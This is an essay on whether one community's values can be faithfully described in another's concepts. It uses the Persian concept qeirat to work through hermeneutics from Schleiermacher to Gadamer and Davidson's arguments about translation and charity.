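# Describing One Culture's Values in Another's Concepts

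## What a faithful description of another community's values would be

One community's moral words rarely correspond one to one with another's. Anthropologists, historians, translators and survey researchers face this problem whenever they report what a group values, because the moral words of the language they write in already have their own uses. Philosophers have argued for about two centuries over how far such a report can succeed and what an interpreter has to know, share or give up to write one.

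The Persian word *qeirat* (also spelled *gheirat*) is a small example of the difficulty. English speakers translate it as "honour", "jealousy" or "protectiveness". *Emotional Reactions to Violations of Honor* (Razavi, Shaban-Azad and Srivastava, 2020) describes it as a moral and emotional concept tied to another Persian word, *namoos*, which refers to the people and things a person feels protective of, such as a partner, a sister, a religion or a country. Based on interviews, the paper sorts the occasions for qeirat into three kinds: someone threatens, mocks or insults one's namoos; an outsider tries to start a romance with one's partner or leers at a relative; or the namoos is the offender, as when a partner is unfaithful.

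No single English word covers all of these. "Jealousy" fits the unfaithful partner and the rival, but nobody would call a man jealous when he hears a stranger mock his country. "Protectiveness" fits the insult but not the infidelity, where the person one would protect has done the harm. "Honour" comes nearest, but it misleads less obviously because readers bring their own idea of honour with them, so a translator who uses it for qeirat still has to explain it. *Who can I count on*, a comparison of the United States and Iran, reports that Iranians who endorsed honour values showed no particular preference for self-reliance. The researchers had predicted one, and they then revised their own concept of honour.

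The Persian word also covers more than family quarrels. Wiktionary lists among its senses zeal and the desire to rise against oppression or defend the powerless. *Recognition The concept of Gheirat In Students' Attitude* (2023), a questionnaire study of 600 University of Tehran students, reports that a man with qeirat thinks it his duty to guard what other people value as well as what is his. It also finds a "profound difference" between qeirat and sexual jealousy.

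### Understanding, translating, agreeing, judging

People can understand another community's value, translate the word for it, agree with it, or judge it, and arguments about other cultures often shift from one of these to another.

Understanding qeirat means knowing what people mean when they use the word, while translating it means finding words in another language that convey the same meaning to a reader who doesn't know the original. Friedrich Schleiermacher, the German Protestant theologian with whom modern theories of interpretation usually start, made this distinction in *Hermeneutics and Criticism* (1838). He observed that people used the term "hermeneutics" both for the art of understanding someone's statements correctly and for the art of conveying them to a third party, and he confined his subject to understanding. A person can do one without the other. A Tehrani who has lived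 in London for twenty years may understand qeirat perfectly well and have no English word for it, and a student with a dictionary can translate it as "honour" without understanding much of what it means.

Understanding a value is different from agreeing with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics* gives the example of someone who reads Thucydides on the Peloponnesian War and comes away with the thought that prudent reasoning is not always persuasive enough to prevent a war. She has understood a claim, which she can now accept or reject. In the same way, an outsider may understand the idea that an insult to a husband is also his wife's business, and think it wrong. Some philosophers hold that interpretation cannot begin without a good deal of background agreement. Even if they are right, it does not follow that an interpreter must agree about the particular value she is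 trying to understand.

A person can judge a value without adopting it. An atheist can admire a monk's obedience without wanting to live that way. Members of a community also judge their own values, sometimes unfavourably. When Razavi and colleagues asked Iranian adults about characters who showed qeirat, they generally saw these characters as warmer but also more obstinate. They also viewed men who showed qeirat more favourably than women who did.

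A description can also carry a judgment without stating it. Wiktionary's first sense for the word starts with a tendency "to control the female members of the family". *Foundations of morality in Iran* (Atari, Graham and Dehghani, 2020) writes of "guarding and protectiveness" towards female kin, partners, the wider family and the country. Both phrases could describe the same father's behaviour. Whichever verb a describer picks will imply approval or disapproval, but she can say so, and say whether members of the community would dispute it.

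### Three tests

The tests below are for judging whether a description of qeirat is faithful. They were made for this discussion, and none of the philosophers in it proposed them as a set.

1. Members of the community recognise the description as an account of what they value.
2. An outsider who relied on the description would apply the word to new cases as members do.
3. The description shows why anyone would care.

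A faithful description should first be one that members of the community recognise as accurate. More than half of the Tehran students said that some people confuse qeirat with jealousy, so many of them would presumably see a description that began "qeirat is a kind of jealousy" as making that mistake. Psychologists studying qeirat have used a similar test. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Complexities and Lessons in Researching Culture-Specific Experiences*, Pooya Razavi recalls that he and his colleagues found no direct English translation, declined to assume that qeirat was a variant of honour or romantic jealousy, and regularly showed their questionnaire items to cultural informants outside the team.

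Recognition is an imperfect test, though, because people readily recognise themselves in a flattering description and may reject an accurate one that is unflattering. They also disagree about what their own concepts mean. Nearly three-quarters of the students said that qeirat had nothing to do with gender, which is hard to reconcile with a dictionary sense about controlling female relatives. The students were a convenience sample at one university, so their answers do not establish what Iranians in general would say. Still, some Iranians would not recognise themselves in a description that presented either view as *the* Iranian view.

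Applying the word to new cases is harder to fake. In a scenario from Razavi and colleagues, a couple are in a car when the spouse at the wheel has a crash, and the other driver insults and curses that spouse. In one version, the passenger feels qeirat and gives the other driver a strong warning. An outsider who had learned that qeirat means sexual jealousy would not expect the word here, since no romantic rival is involved, but one who had learned that it concerns threats and insults to people one feels protective towards would get the case right without having seen it before.

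Razavi and colleagues had Iranian adults report how strongly they would feel qeirat in 104 common scenarios. To test a description of qeirat, a researcher could give the same scenarios to outsiders who had read only that description, and compare their guesses with the Iranians' ratings. She would have to add similar situations that don't call up qeirat, because all 104 scenarios can, and knowing a word includes knowing when it doesn't apply.

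But an outsider might pass even that test by memorising a pattern. He may notice that Persian speakers say "qeirat" when a person's face changes after someone slights their relative. He could then sort new cases fairly well and still have no idea why a grown man would get out of a car over a few words. A description passes the third test when it lets the outsider understand why people care. Here it would explain that people are attached to their relatives, that an injury to a relative is partly their own, and that letting an insult pass might look like not caring. Iranians would have to say whether they see that last part the same way. A sympathetic outsider can easily invent a point that members never had in mind, so the third test needs the first as a check.

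Qeirat can be described reasonably well as a readiness to be stirred, and to act, when someone threatens, insults or betrays the people and things one feels bound to protect. This description covers the crash, the rival and the unfaithful partner. It does less well with the duty to guard what *other* people value, and the phrase "bound to protect" depends on namoos, which a fuller description would also have to explain.

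### Why moral concepts might live in shared practices

Explaining namoos means explaining who owes what to whom in an Iranian family, so a description that starts with one word soon covers much of a way of life. Communitarian political philosophers would expect this.

Bell (2024) defines communitarianism as the idea that communities largely shape human identities, and that this should inform moral and political judgment, policies and institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* (2001), it began as a reaction to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Alasdair MacIntyre, Charles Taylor, Michael Walzer and Michael Sandel drew on Aristotle and Hegel to dispute Rawls's assumption that, as the encyclopedia's current entry puts it, government's main task is to secure and fairly distribute the liberties and resources individuals need to lead freely chosen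 lives. "Communitarianism" is a convenient name for this family of arguments, but it was critics who gave the four the label. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Communitarianism* quotes MacIntyre denying that he had ever been a communitarian, and adds that Taylor and Walzer call themselves liberals and that Sandel prefers "republican".

MacIntyre's argument about where people get their moral concepts matters for describing another community's values. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he rejects the view that autonomous individuals work out what they ought to do from abstract principles. He traces this view to Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, who held that human life is solitary by nature and social only by habit and convention. MacIntyre follows Aristotle in holding that human life is social by nature, and that people become capable of moral reasoning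 through their formation in communities and the practices they share there.

For qeirat, the argument might be that a child in Isfahan learns the word from hearing people use it, not from a definition. She hears an aunt use it to praise a cousin who spoke up at a wedding, and hears a neighbour reproach her uncle for having none, and she picks up who counts as whose namoos. She learns the word, the relationships and the habits of praise and blame together. Someone who takes the word without the rest has a few examples of its use but no way to extend it to new cases.

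A learner clearly needs some acquaintance with a practice to pick up its words, but the stronger claim, that the words have no meaning away from the practice, seems doubtful. Persian took qeirat from Arabic, so the word has survived at least one move between communities, though its meaning may have changed. The Tehran students grew up with the practice and still did not all agree about the word, so sharing a practice does not remove all argument about what a concept covers.

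### Different values and inexpressible ones

Communitarian arguments can make it sound as though one community's morality cannot be expressed in another's terms at all. That claim is distinct from the claim that moralities differ in what they praise and forbid and in how they rank things.

Neither implies the other. People who share a language can disagree bitterly about morals, as English speakers do about abortion. And people without a matching word may act much alike. Plenty of English speakers, who have no word for qeirat, would get out of that car and give the other driver a strong warning.

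Saying that a value "cannot be expressed" in another language may mean that the language has no single equivalent word, or that no combination of its existing words will do. It may also mean that no explanation would help, however long, even one that borrowed the foreign word and taught the reader how to use it. Razavi makes the weakest of these claims when he says that qeirat has no direct translation into English, and he and his colleagues went on to describe it in English at some length.

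Schleiermacher made the far stronger claim that thinking is inner speech, that individuals can think only those thoughts for which their language has established concepts, and that a new thought cannot be communicated if the language lacks the terms. Taken literally, this means an English reader could not even think about qeirat until English had a concept for it. But in the same text, Schleiermacher also says that language comes into being through speaking, and that it takes shape in a unique way in each person. If so, a language's concepts are not fixed, and an English speaker who explains namoos patiently enough may be adding to them. It is less clear whether her readers have then understood qeirat in English or have started to learn some Persian.

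### Interpretation from Schleiermacher to Heidegger

Schleiermacher spent much of his career on how outsiders should proceed, teaching hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, at Halle and Berlin from 1805. Earlier writers had mostly written rules for particular kinds of text, above all the Bible, but he wanted an account that would apply to any use of language.

He thought an interpreter had to attend to both the language that a speaker shares with everyone else and the speaker's individual way of using it. There is no rule for combining them, so the interpreter compares the text with others of its period, guesses what is distinctive in it, and goes back to check. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*, he warned especially about cases that look easy, because what seems rational or coherent to the interpreter may hide something deeply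 unfamiliar. She can avoid filtering the other person's speech through her own frame of mind only if she systematically examines her own assumptions. Qeirat over a rival, for example, looks so much like jealousy that an English observer might never think to ask about the insult in the car.

This back-and-forth is called the hermeneutic circle. As Inwood (1998) explains in *Hermeneutics*, we cannot understand a whole, such as a text, unless we understand its parts, or the parts unless we understand the whole. In practice, this circularity is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A reader starts with a rough idea of namoos, uses it to make sense of qeirat, and then has to widen her idea of namoos when she encounters qeirat towards a country.

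Later in the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Dilthey extended the theory from texts to the study of human life generally. He wanted to show that history and the other human sciences could be rigorous without copying physics. He argued that natural scientists explain outer events, while students of human affairs try to understand lived experience. To do this, he formed a hypothesis about the experience behind an expression, then corrected it by comparing it critically with other historical evidence. An interviewer who asks twenty Iranians about qeirat and revises her account after each conversation is using roughly this method.

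Schleiermacher and Dilthey had looked for a good method of interpretation. In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger argued that people interpret all the time, simply by finding their way about in a world they did not choose, so interpretation is not primarily a method. Before anyone sets out to study something, her situation has already settled much of what will strike her as relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* gives the example of a work of art, which a viewer must already take as something, if only as paint marks on canvas, before she can see it as a thing to understand.

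This makes Schleiermacher's advice harder to follow. An interpreter can examine some of her assumptions, but on Heidegger's account she relies on other assumptions while doing so. Inwood asks whether every interpretation is arbitrary, or at least endlessly revisable, if we inevitably bring presuppositions to what we interpret. Hans-Georg Gadamer, who had worked as Heidegger's assistant at Marburg, thought that these presuppositions made understanding possible.

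## How the interpreter's own concepts enter the description

An English speaker who meets the word *qeirat* for the first time will probably think of jealousy. This guess is wrong, but she needs some such guess to begin understanding the word. Gadamer (1960) built his theory of interpretation in *Truth and Method* on this observation. He argued that a person trying to understand a text is always projecting. She finds an initial meaning only because she came to the text expecting something, and she immediately uses that meaning to guess at the meaning of the whole. Understanding consists in working out this guess and correcting it as she reads on.

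Gadamer's word for these expectations is *Vorurteil*, which his translators render as "prejudice". The English word sounds accusatory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the German literally means a pre-judgment, and Gadamer wanted to recover that older, neutral sense. A prejudgment may turn out true or false, and people can't tell in advance which of theirs will help and which will mislead them. He thought Enlightenment writers were themselves prejudiced against prejudice as such. He worried about hidden prejudgments, because people can't correct assumptions they don't know they are making.

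### From a first guess to a shared question

Gadamer did not offer his account as a procedure, but Hayashi's *Hermeneutics and the Possibility of Cross-Cultural Understanding* reconstructs an order of events from it. To illustrate how that order might apply to qeirat, suppose an English researcher is interviewing an Iranian man who felt qeirat after a crash like the one in Razavi and colleagues' scenario and got out to warn the driver who had cursed his wife.

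The researcher brings at least two prejudgments to the interview. One, which she could state if asked, is that "qeirat" is Persian for jealousy. The other, which she has never put into words, is that an adult who is insulted should be the one to answer.

She also has to start by assuming that the man is making sense. Gadamer calls this the fore-conception of completeness, the assumption that what the interpreter hears or reads forms a coherent whole and is true. Without it, an interpreter can blame every oddity on the speaker. If the researcher is ready to think the man muddled, she can dismiss his use of qeirat about a car crash as a misuse of the word for jealousy, and she learns nothing. She may still decide later that he is muddled, because the assumption is open to revision.

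But the story has no rival, contrary to her expectation. Either the man has misused his own language or "jealousy" is a bad translation, and since she has assumed that he is coherent, she suspects the translation. On Hayashi's reading of Gadamer, this is how we discover hidden prejudgments, which we don't notice until something strange exposes them. She gives up the dictionary equivalent first. She notices her other assumption only later, when she asks why he didn't leave his wife to answer for herself and he finds the question odd.

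Gadamer says that a prejudgment really comes into play only when its owner puts it at risk, which means treating the matter as open. He therefore rejects two easy options for the researcher, keeping her assumption and explaining the man's reaction as an Iranian custom, or dropping her assumption and accepting his view. She has to ask whether an insult to a man's wife is an injury to him. Her own thoughts on this belong in the conversation, including any memory of how she felt when a stranger was rude to her mother and any sense that a man who answers for his wife has taken something away from her.

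Gadamer contrasts this kind of conversation with a therapy session and with the interrogation of a suspect. In both, the listener treats what the other person says as evidence about that person. A researcher who asks only why Iranians feel as they do is closer to the interrogator. She may collect a lot of accurate information, but she never lets it affect her own views about insults.

Her next guess is that people feel qeirat when an outsider harms someone they are bound to protect. This covers the crash but not the unfaithful partner, who is not an outsider, so she has to revise her guess again. This is the hermeneutic circle described earlier, but now the interpreter must also correct her own assumptions. The psychologists who revised their concept of honour after their prediction about self-reliance failed in Iran are a real example of one round of this process.

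Gadamer calls the last stage a fusion of horizons. A horizon is everything a person can see from a particular vantage point. When horizons fuse, the two parties come to share a language for discussing the matter, one that neither had at the start. In the interview, they might arrive at the question of who may take offence on whose behalf, which neither had asked before. Her view and his are two answers to it. She can now see "let her speak for herself" as one position among several, and he may notice that he had never considered whether his wife wanted defending. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that on Gadamer's account both horizons have to change, and that the dominant one does not absorb the weaker.

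If both have to change, how much of her own outlook does the researcher have to give up? Georgia Warnke poses a version of this question as a dilemma, which Larrauri Pertierra's *On Gadamerian Hermeneutics* (2020) applies to conversations between cultures. If the researcher's own culture determines how her thinking changes, the Iranian seems to have contributed nothing, but if he determines it, her ties to her own culture seem to have stopped guiding her. Larrauri Pertierra answers that fusion lets her keep her earlier view. She has to see how the Iranian's view could seem right from his position, but she can hold both views in mind while believing only one.

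This result is weaker than some of Gadamer's sentences suggest, since he writes of grasping the rightness of what the other person says and becoming "at one" on the subject. But the weaker result is enough for description. The researcher can describe qeirat accurately and still think that wives should answer for themselves.

### Why the interpreter can neither leave her standpoint nor be trapped in it

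After such an interview, a careful researcher may wish she had set aside her English assumptions. Some historians have made this a rule and tried to describe a past age only in its own concepts. In a later chapter of *Truth and Method*, Gadamer judges them more naive than historians who never think about the problem. Unreflective historians make a strange past look familiar by describing it in whatever words come naturally. Those who resolve to think only in the concepts of the past have noticed this danger, but Gadamer thinks they are pursuing a "naive illusion".

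He thinks the rule makes sense only in relation to the concepts the interpreter already has. His objection is not just that the rule is too hard to keep, since she should then still keep it as far as she could. Someone who asks what qeirat means "in Iranian terms" is already contrasting those terms with others, and a description without any English concepts would just be a passage of Persian. Similarly, someone who imagines herself in another person's position has to bring what she knows and cares about, or she will not notice how the other person differs.

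Gadamer also denies that people are shut inside their own culture. Horizons move as people move, and he regards the closed horizon around a culture as an abstraction. He rejects as specious an argument that starts from language. According to this argument, the words of a native speaker's own language seem to her to fit things so well that no foreign word could do as well. The more sensitive a scholar becomes to this, the more untranslatable everything foreign looks, until it is hard to see how anyone could understand a text in another language. Gadamer thinks the scholar's sensitivity instead supports the possibility of understanding. On one reading, this is because a person can notice what "honour" leaves out of qeirat only if she has understood some of what is missing.

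This seems right, but it shows only that some of the meaning gets across. Gadamer goes further and says that speakers of every language can say everything they want to, in that language's own way. He attributes this claim to linguistics and doesn't argue for it.

He is more helpful on how a language takes in a foreign idea. He argues that people keep forming their concepts as they apply familiar words to new cases, rather than sorting those cases into fixed categories. By the last paragraph of a long English essay on qeirat, the word "honour" no longer means quite what it did in the first. If so, an English speaker who starts without the concept can acquire it through English, which counts against the limit that Schleiermacher set on thought.

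### Translation as interpretation

The interpreter's contribution is easier to see in translation than in conversation, because a translator has to settle on a written wording. She must preserve the meaning while making it work in a language with different words and habits, and Gadamer concludes that every translation is an interpretation. To bring out one feature of the original, she has to play down or suppress others. Where the original is unclear, she still has to write something definite. So a serious translation, he says, is "clearer and flatter than the original". He allows for rare exceptions, such as Stefan George's German version of Baudelaire's *Les fleurs du mal*, which he thought gave the poems an odd new vigour.

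Qeirat can lose its ambiguity in translation. A Persian speaker who says that his cousin has qeirat can leave the listener to work out how much warmth and how much obstinacy he means. An English translator who writes that the cousin "stands by his family" or "is touchy about his family" has decided this for the reader, emphasizing warmth in the first case and obstinacy in the second. Both versions are clearer than the Persian, but the translator has added that clarity. A note explaining the ambiguity can partly make up for its loss. Gadamer observes that translators often have to give an interpretive paraphrase to make a text intelligible.

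He points out that people who really know a foreign language think in it rather than translate it. Those who depend on an interpreter give up some of their independence, because the real meeting of minds takes place between the interpreters. An English reader of a study of qeirat likewise depends on the bilingual members of the research team to report a meeting of minds that she did not take part in.

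Gadamer also describes a conversation in which each person speaks his own language and understands the other's. He says nothing is more difficult, and one of the two languages always tends to establish itself as the medium, "as if impelled by a higher force". In the interview about the crash, once the man and the researcher have slipped into English, he must either choose among her words "honour", "jealousy" and "pride" or keep repeating a word she has not yet mastered. Gadamer doesn't ask in this passage which language usually becomes the medium or why, and readers who share Jürgen Habermas's complaint that Gadamer neglected power will see this omission as an example.

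### Interpreting without a shared tradition

Gadamer worked out his theory mainly for old texts. A German philosopher who reads Plato belongs to a tradition that Plato helped to form. Even if the dialogues puzzle him, generations of readers have shaped what he finds worth asking about them. Gadamer calls this influence the history of effect. Hayashi argues that Gadamer's account of understanding depends on it, because an interpreter needs some prior acquaintance with the subject to form even a first guess. For old texts, the shared tradition supplies that acquaintance, but two cultures may have no such tradition in common. Hayashi aims the objection at Charles Taylor, who adapted the fusion of horizons to the study of other societies, but it applies to anyone who uses Gadamer in this way.

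Hayashi looks for substitutes, one of which is the set of circumstances that people face everywhere, such as birth, death and drought. If an observer sees that a ritual takes place whenever the rains fail, she knows what it concerns and can start guessing whether the participants hope to bring on rain or to hold a frightened community together. Hayashi admits that this works less well for marriage, since an observer has to interpret a good deal before she can recognise one. Qeirat is closer to marriage in this respect. Anybody can see a man's face change when a driver shouts at the woman beside him, but an observer has to interpret what she sees to know that the woman is his wife, that the words were an insult and that the woman counts among his namoos.

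His other candidate is contact between the cultures. He suggests that trade, war and migration, if they go on long enough, may form a "tradition of interactions" that both sides can draw on. He doesn't develop the idea, though it seems the more promising one for qeirat. Dictionary makers, emigrants and mixed families have been explaining Persian words to English speakers for a long time, and a researcher who starts now inherits their explanations and their mistakes.

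Understanding across cultures may still be possible despite this objection, because English speakers can start interpreting qeirat from their own history of duels and family honour. But they have less reason to trust that starting point than a philosopher reading Plato, whose prejudgments come partly from Plato and so have some chance of being relevant. The English idea of honour does not come from qeirat, and the failed prediction about self-reliance shows that a plausible resemblance can mislead. An interpreter without a shared tradition therefore needs more outside checks on her guesses than Gadamer's reader of old texts does.

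Hayashi also asks what should happen when two people discuss a value in good faith, with no political or economic pressure on either, and still can't agree on what it means. As far as he can see, Gadamer's theory leaves them nothing to do but keep talking, and he finds this unsatisfying.

### Whether fusion absorbs the other person

Robert Bernasconi's criticism also covers conversations in which the interpreter believes she has succeeded. In *Possibility of Hermeneutic Conversation and Ethics*, Mehmel sets out and answers this criticism, which Bernasconi made in a 1995 article titled after the protest "You don't know what I'm talking about". Suppose an Iranian woman says this after hearing the researcher's account of qeirat. On Gadamer's theory, the two must have a common subject and be on the way to some agreement about it. Bernasconi replies that assuming even a common topic imposes a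 model on the woman without listening to her, since she denies that they have one. He suspects that Gadamer's interpreter only ever recognises the other person as a version of herself. Gadamer himself warns, in a note in *Truth and Method*, that an interpreter may "appropriate" other people in her own understanding and so fail to recognise their otherness.

Joseph Gruber defends Gadamer by arguing that the process never ends. If an interpreter ever absorbed the other person completely, that person could no longer challenge her, and Gadamer thinks people need such challenges because their self-knowledge is never complete. Gruber adds that a person wholly beyond understanding could not challenge the interpreter either. Once the researcher has declared the Iranian woman unintelligible, she has decided everything about the woman in advance and has no reason to keep listening.

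Mehmel accepts this reply for people but not for texts. A text cannot change its words or object to a reading. The interpreter has to speak for it, so it can surprise her only as far as her own outlook allows. He therefore thinks Bernasconi is largely right about texts. A living person, however, can come back the next day and say that the researcher got it wrong. Mehmel also differs in taking the protest "you don't understand me" as an invitation to go on, because in ordinary life people say it when they doubt that they can make themselves understood but still hope that the listener will change.

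He may concede too much about texts. The researcher's first guess, "jealousy", could have failed with a text as easily as in an interview, because a story about qeirat with no rival in it is hard to reconcile with that translation. But if the researcher tries to explain the story away, only a speaker can object.

Mehmel's defence protects the people being described only while someone is still consulting them, so it matters how a writer describing a community's values works. Razavi's cultural informants could object to a questionnaire item, but a writer who works from dictionaries and earlier studies gives nobody that chance, however open-minded she is. Once she publishes, the people she describes may never read what she wrote.

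### How to tell a correct interpretation from a wrong one

A speaker's objection is good evidence of a mistake, but speakers can be wrong about themselves, and some critics wanted a firmer standard than continued conversation. The American literary critic E. D. Hirsch distinguished a text's meaning, which he identified with what its author meant, from its significance, which is how that meaning bears on a reader's concerns. In his view, only significance varies from reader to reader, and an interpretation is correct if it recovers the meaning. The Italian legal scholar Emilio Betti similarly complained that Gadamer had given up objectivity by letting interpreters put their own meaning into a text and call it interpretation.

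Anyone describing another community needs something like Hirsch's distinction to separate what the Iranian man meant when he said he felt qeirat from what the English researcher came to think about her mother. Readers of a study of Iranian values want to know what the man meant. However, Hirsch's standard, the speaker's intention, fits a sentence better than a word. The man can say what he meant on that occasion, but the word "qeirat" has no author and is used by millions of speakers. The Tehran students who disagreed about whether it had anything to do with gender were disagreeing about what the word means, and appealing to speakers' intentions will not settle that when they intend different things.

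Gadamer holds that no interpretation is correct "in itself", because each has to reach particular people in a language they understand. He also insists that every interpretation involves a claim to correctness that is more than an expression of taste. These views are compatible if English and Japanese accounts of qeirat can differ in emphasis and comparison and both be right about the same thing. But they don't explain how to discover that one of the accounts is wrong. Gadamer could reply that he never promised to explain this, since he wrote that he was concerned with "what happens to us over and above our wanting and doing" and was not prescribing a method. That is a fair defence of his book, but a researcher with two drafts still has to choose between them.

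Gadamer does give the interpreter one test: a prejudgment is justified if it holds up as she works through the details. Larrauri Pertierra (2022), in *Gadamer's Historically Effected and Effective Consciousness*, doubts that this is enough, because two interpreters might each reach a coherent reading of the same subject and still contradict each other. Gadamer expects further dialogue to resolve such conflicts, but if dialogue never ends, it might as easily produce new ones. Larrauri Pertierra finds a possible solution in Gadamer's idea of a single horizon that would contain everything anyone could truly say about the subject. Interpreters could then measure progress by how close they had come to it. However, no human being can occupy that horizon, and he argues that even this ideal would not rule out relativism, the possibility that contradictory readings are equally good. Two years earlier,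 he had defended Gadamer on this point, arguing that people who can partly reconcile their views are not closed off from one another.

The danger he describes is real for qeirat. One researcher could describe it as control of female relatives and another as care for the people closest to oneself, and each could go through a long list of cases and find that they fit her description.

Even so, some of the evidence counts against each description. The first does not easily fit the women in Razavi and colleagues' study who show qeirat, or the people who feel it towards their country. The second does not explain why Iranians judged those women less favourably than men who behaved the same way. These findings give an interpreter grounds for rejecting both drafts as they stand, even if she has no standard for a perfect description and does not know when she can stop revising.

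## Whether a moral language could be untranslatable

A researcher studying qeirat can consult dictionaries and bilingual colleagues. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who has neither, because she is the first outsider to meet the speakers of the language she wants to learn. He called her task radical translation. She can observe what people say and what is happening when they say it. Once she has worked out their signs for yes and no, she can also say sentences to them and see whether they agree.

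In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". A linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" whenever another rabbit appears. The speaker says yes every time. But he would also say yes if the word meant a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or an attached part of a rabbit, since these are present whenever a rabbit is. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but first she has to decide which of his expressions means "the same". By changing that decision, she can keep any of the three translations. Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He thought there was no further fact about which manual was right.

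Quine's linguist has too many translations to choose from, but other writers worried that an interpreter might have none. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science quoted in *Radical Alternatives* (2024), suggested that some ways of thinking might be so alien that it would make sense to say "I understand my dog, or even my chrysanthemums, better than I understand those people". If a community's morality were this alien, nobody could describe its values in English at all.

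### Davidson's argument against radically different schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make good sense of the idea of an untranslatable language. His targets included the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that speakers of Hopi and English organise experience differently, and Thomas Kuhn, who called successive scientific theories incommensurable. Davidson took "incommensurable" to mean that neither theory can be translated into the other's language. He pointed out that Whorf said Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", then used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

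The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that cannot be translated into each other.
2. If nobody could translate any significant part of what a group utters, nobody would have evidence that the group was speaking a language.
3. If an interpreter can translate some of it, she can locate the untranslatable part only against a background of successful translation, which requires her to assume that she and the speakers agree about most things.
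4. So nobody could be in a position to judge that another group's concepts or beliefs were radically different from her own.

Davidson admits that it would be cheating to make translatability part of the definition of a language. He argues instead that speech involves attitudes we could hardly attribute to a speaker without being able to translate him. If we take a man to be asserting that perseverance keeps honour bright, we have to credit him with believing this and intending to present himself as believing it. It is hard to see how we could credit him with anything so specific if we could not translate his words.

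Davidson then asks whether we could recognise an alien scheme in some other way, such as by its "organising" the world or "fitting" it. A person organises a closet by arranging the things inside it, so a language that organises the world must already pick out many separate things, much as ours does. A set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is just a set of true sentences, so an alien scheme would be one that was "largely true but not translatable". But Davidson doubts that we understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence in it: "La nieve es blanca" is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" translate the Spanish sentence.

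Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, raises the objection that conceptual schemes might relate to the world in some way other than organising or fitting it. He thinks Davidson doesn't need this part of the argument, though, because if nobody could judge that part of a language was untranslatable, nobody could judge that all of it was. On this view, the argument depends on whether interpretation requires as much agreement as Davidson claims.

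Davidson's reason for thinking so starts with an example about two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You work out what he believes and what he means at the same time, and you reinterpret his word because otherwise you would have to assume he made an unlikely mistake.

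The field linguist has to do this with every word at once. She knows which sentences people accept as true, but that depends on both what the sentences mean and what the people believe. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume at the start that they are mostly right by her own standards, and to match their sentences with conditions that she thinks hold when they accept them. Goldberg illustrates the principle with a deliberately bad translation, "'La nieve es blanca' is true if and only if grass is green." The statement is correct, since snow is white and grass is green. An interpreter still rejects it as a translation because people say the Spanish sentence around snow, and she assumes that they believe roughly what she would believe in their place.

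Davidson writes that charity "is forced on us", since without it an interpreter has no way to begin. He still leaves room for disagreement, since she can allow for mistakes she can explain and for the effects of people's upbringing. He also refuses to conclude that all humans share one conceptual scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same. Goldberg objects that if all languages can be translated into one another, we could call what they have in common a scheme and contrast it with noises that are not language.

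### How much moral agreement charity needs

David Cooper applied this reasoning to ethics in "Moral Relativism" (1978), arguing that we can identify another community's beliefs as moral beliefs only if they largely agree with ours. Davidson similarly held in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) and "The Objectivity of Values" (1995) that an interpreter has to match a speaker's values with her own often enough to make sense of their differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that if they are right, moral disagreements between societies cannot be more significant than the agreements, and philosophers can know this without help from anthropology.

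That is a lot to establish without fieldwork, and the same article gives a reason for doubt. If another society seemed to disagree with us about almost everything to do with trees, we would suspect that we had mistranslated their word for "tree". We would be slower to suspect this if they only laughed at different things, because we know that people vary in what amuses them. Moral words might be more like "amusing" than "tree".

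Part of the difference is in how an interpreter identifies the word. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), Davidson's interpreter works out what an utterance is about by looking for something in the surroundings that causes both the speaker's reaction and her own. This works well for words like "rabbit" and "snow". With "amusing", she can use the laughter as a guide, even if she finds nothing funny herself.

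The English philosopher R. M. Hare had made a similar suggestion about "good" in *The Language of Morals* (1952). In his example, a missionary lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they apply their word for "good" to people who collect scalps. The missionary can still tell that the word means "good" because the islanders use it to commend people. If Hare is right, an interpreter can recognise moral approval without sharing it.

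Hare's example seems to me a good answer to anyone who thinks interpretation requires agreement about which practices are right. But to recognise commendation, the missionary still has to see that the islanders want their children to resemble the people they praise, and that reproach hurts them. He also has to know roughly what they count as help or injury. So charity probably requires agreement about some basic things that matter to people, but still allows a great deal of disagreement about practices such as collecting scalps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a limit of this kind as a possible reply to Davidson, who thought his argument covered evaluations as well as factual beliefs.

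### When "good" might be a mistranslation

Suppose the linguist has translated an invented word, *tavo*, as "good". She then sees a man flog a ten-year-old boy until he bleeds, and the people watching nod and say "tavo". Either they approve of something she thinks is terrible, or her translation is wrong. Her choice resembles the one in the yawl example, but knowing that the speakers have good eyesight won't help her decide.

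She has to find out what else they call tavo. Perhaps they use the word for sharing food in a hard winter, returning a stray goat and sitting up with a sick neighbour, but never for cheating. Perhaps they also urge their children to be tavo, and a man is ashamed to hear that others think he isn't. If so, she could remove the disagreement about flogging only by giving the word another meaning, such as "severe", which would make these other remarks very odd. The principle of charity therefore supports the conclusion that tavo means "good" and that these people disagree with her about flogging.

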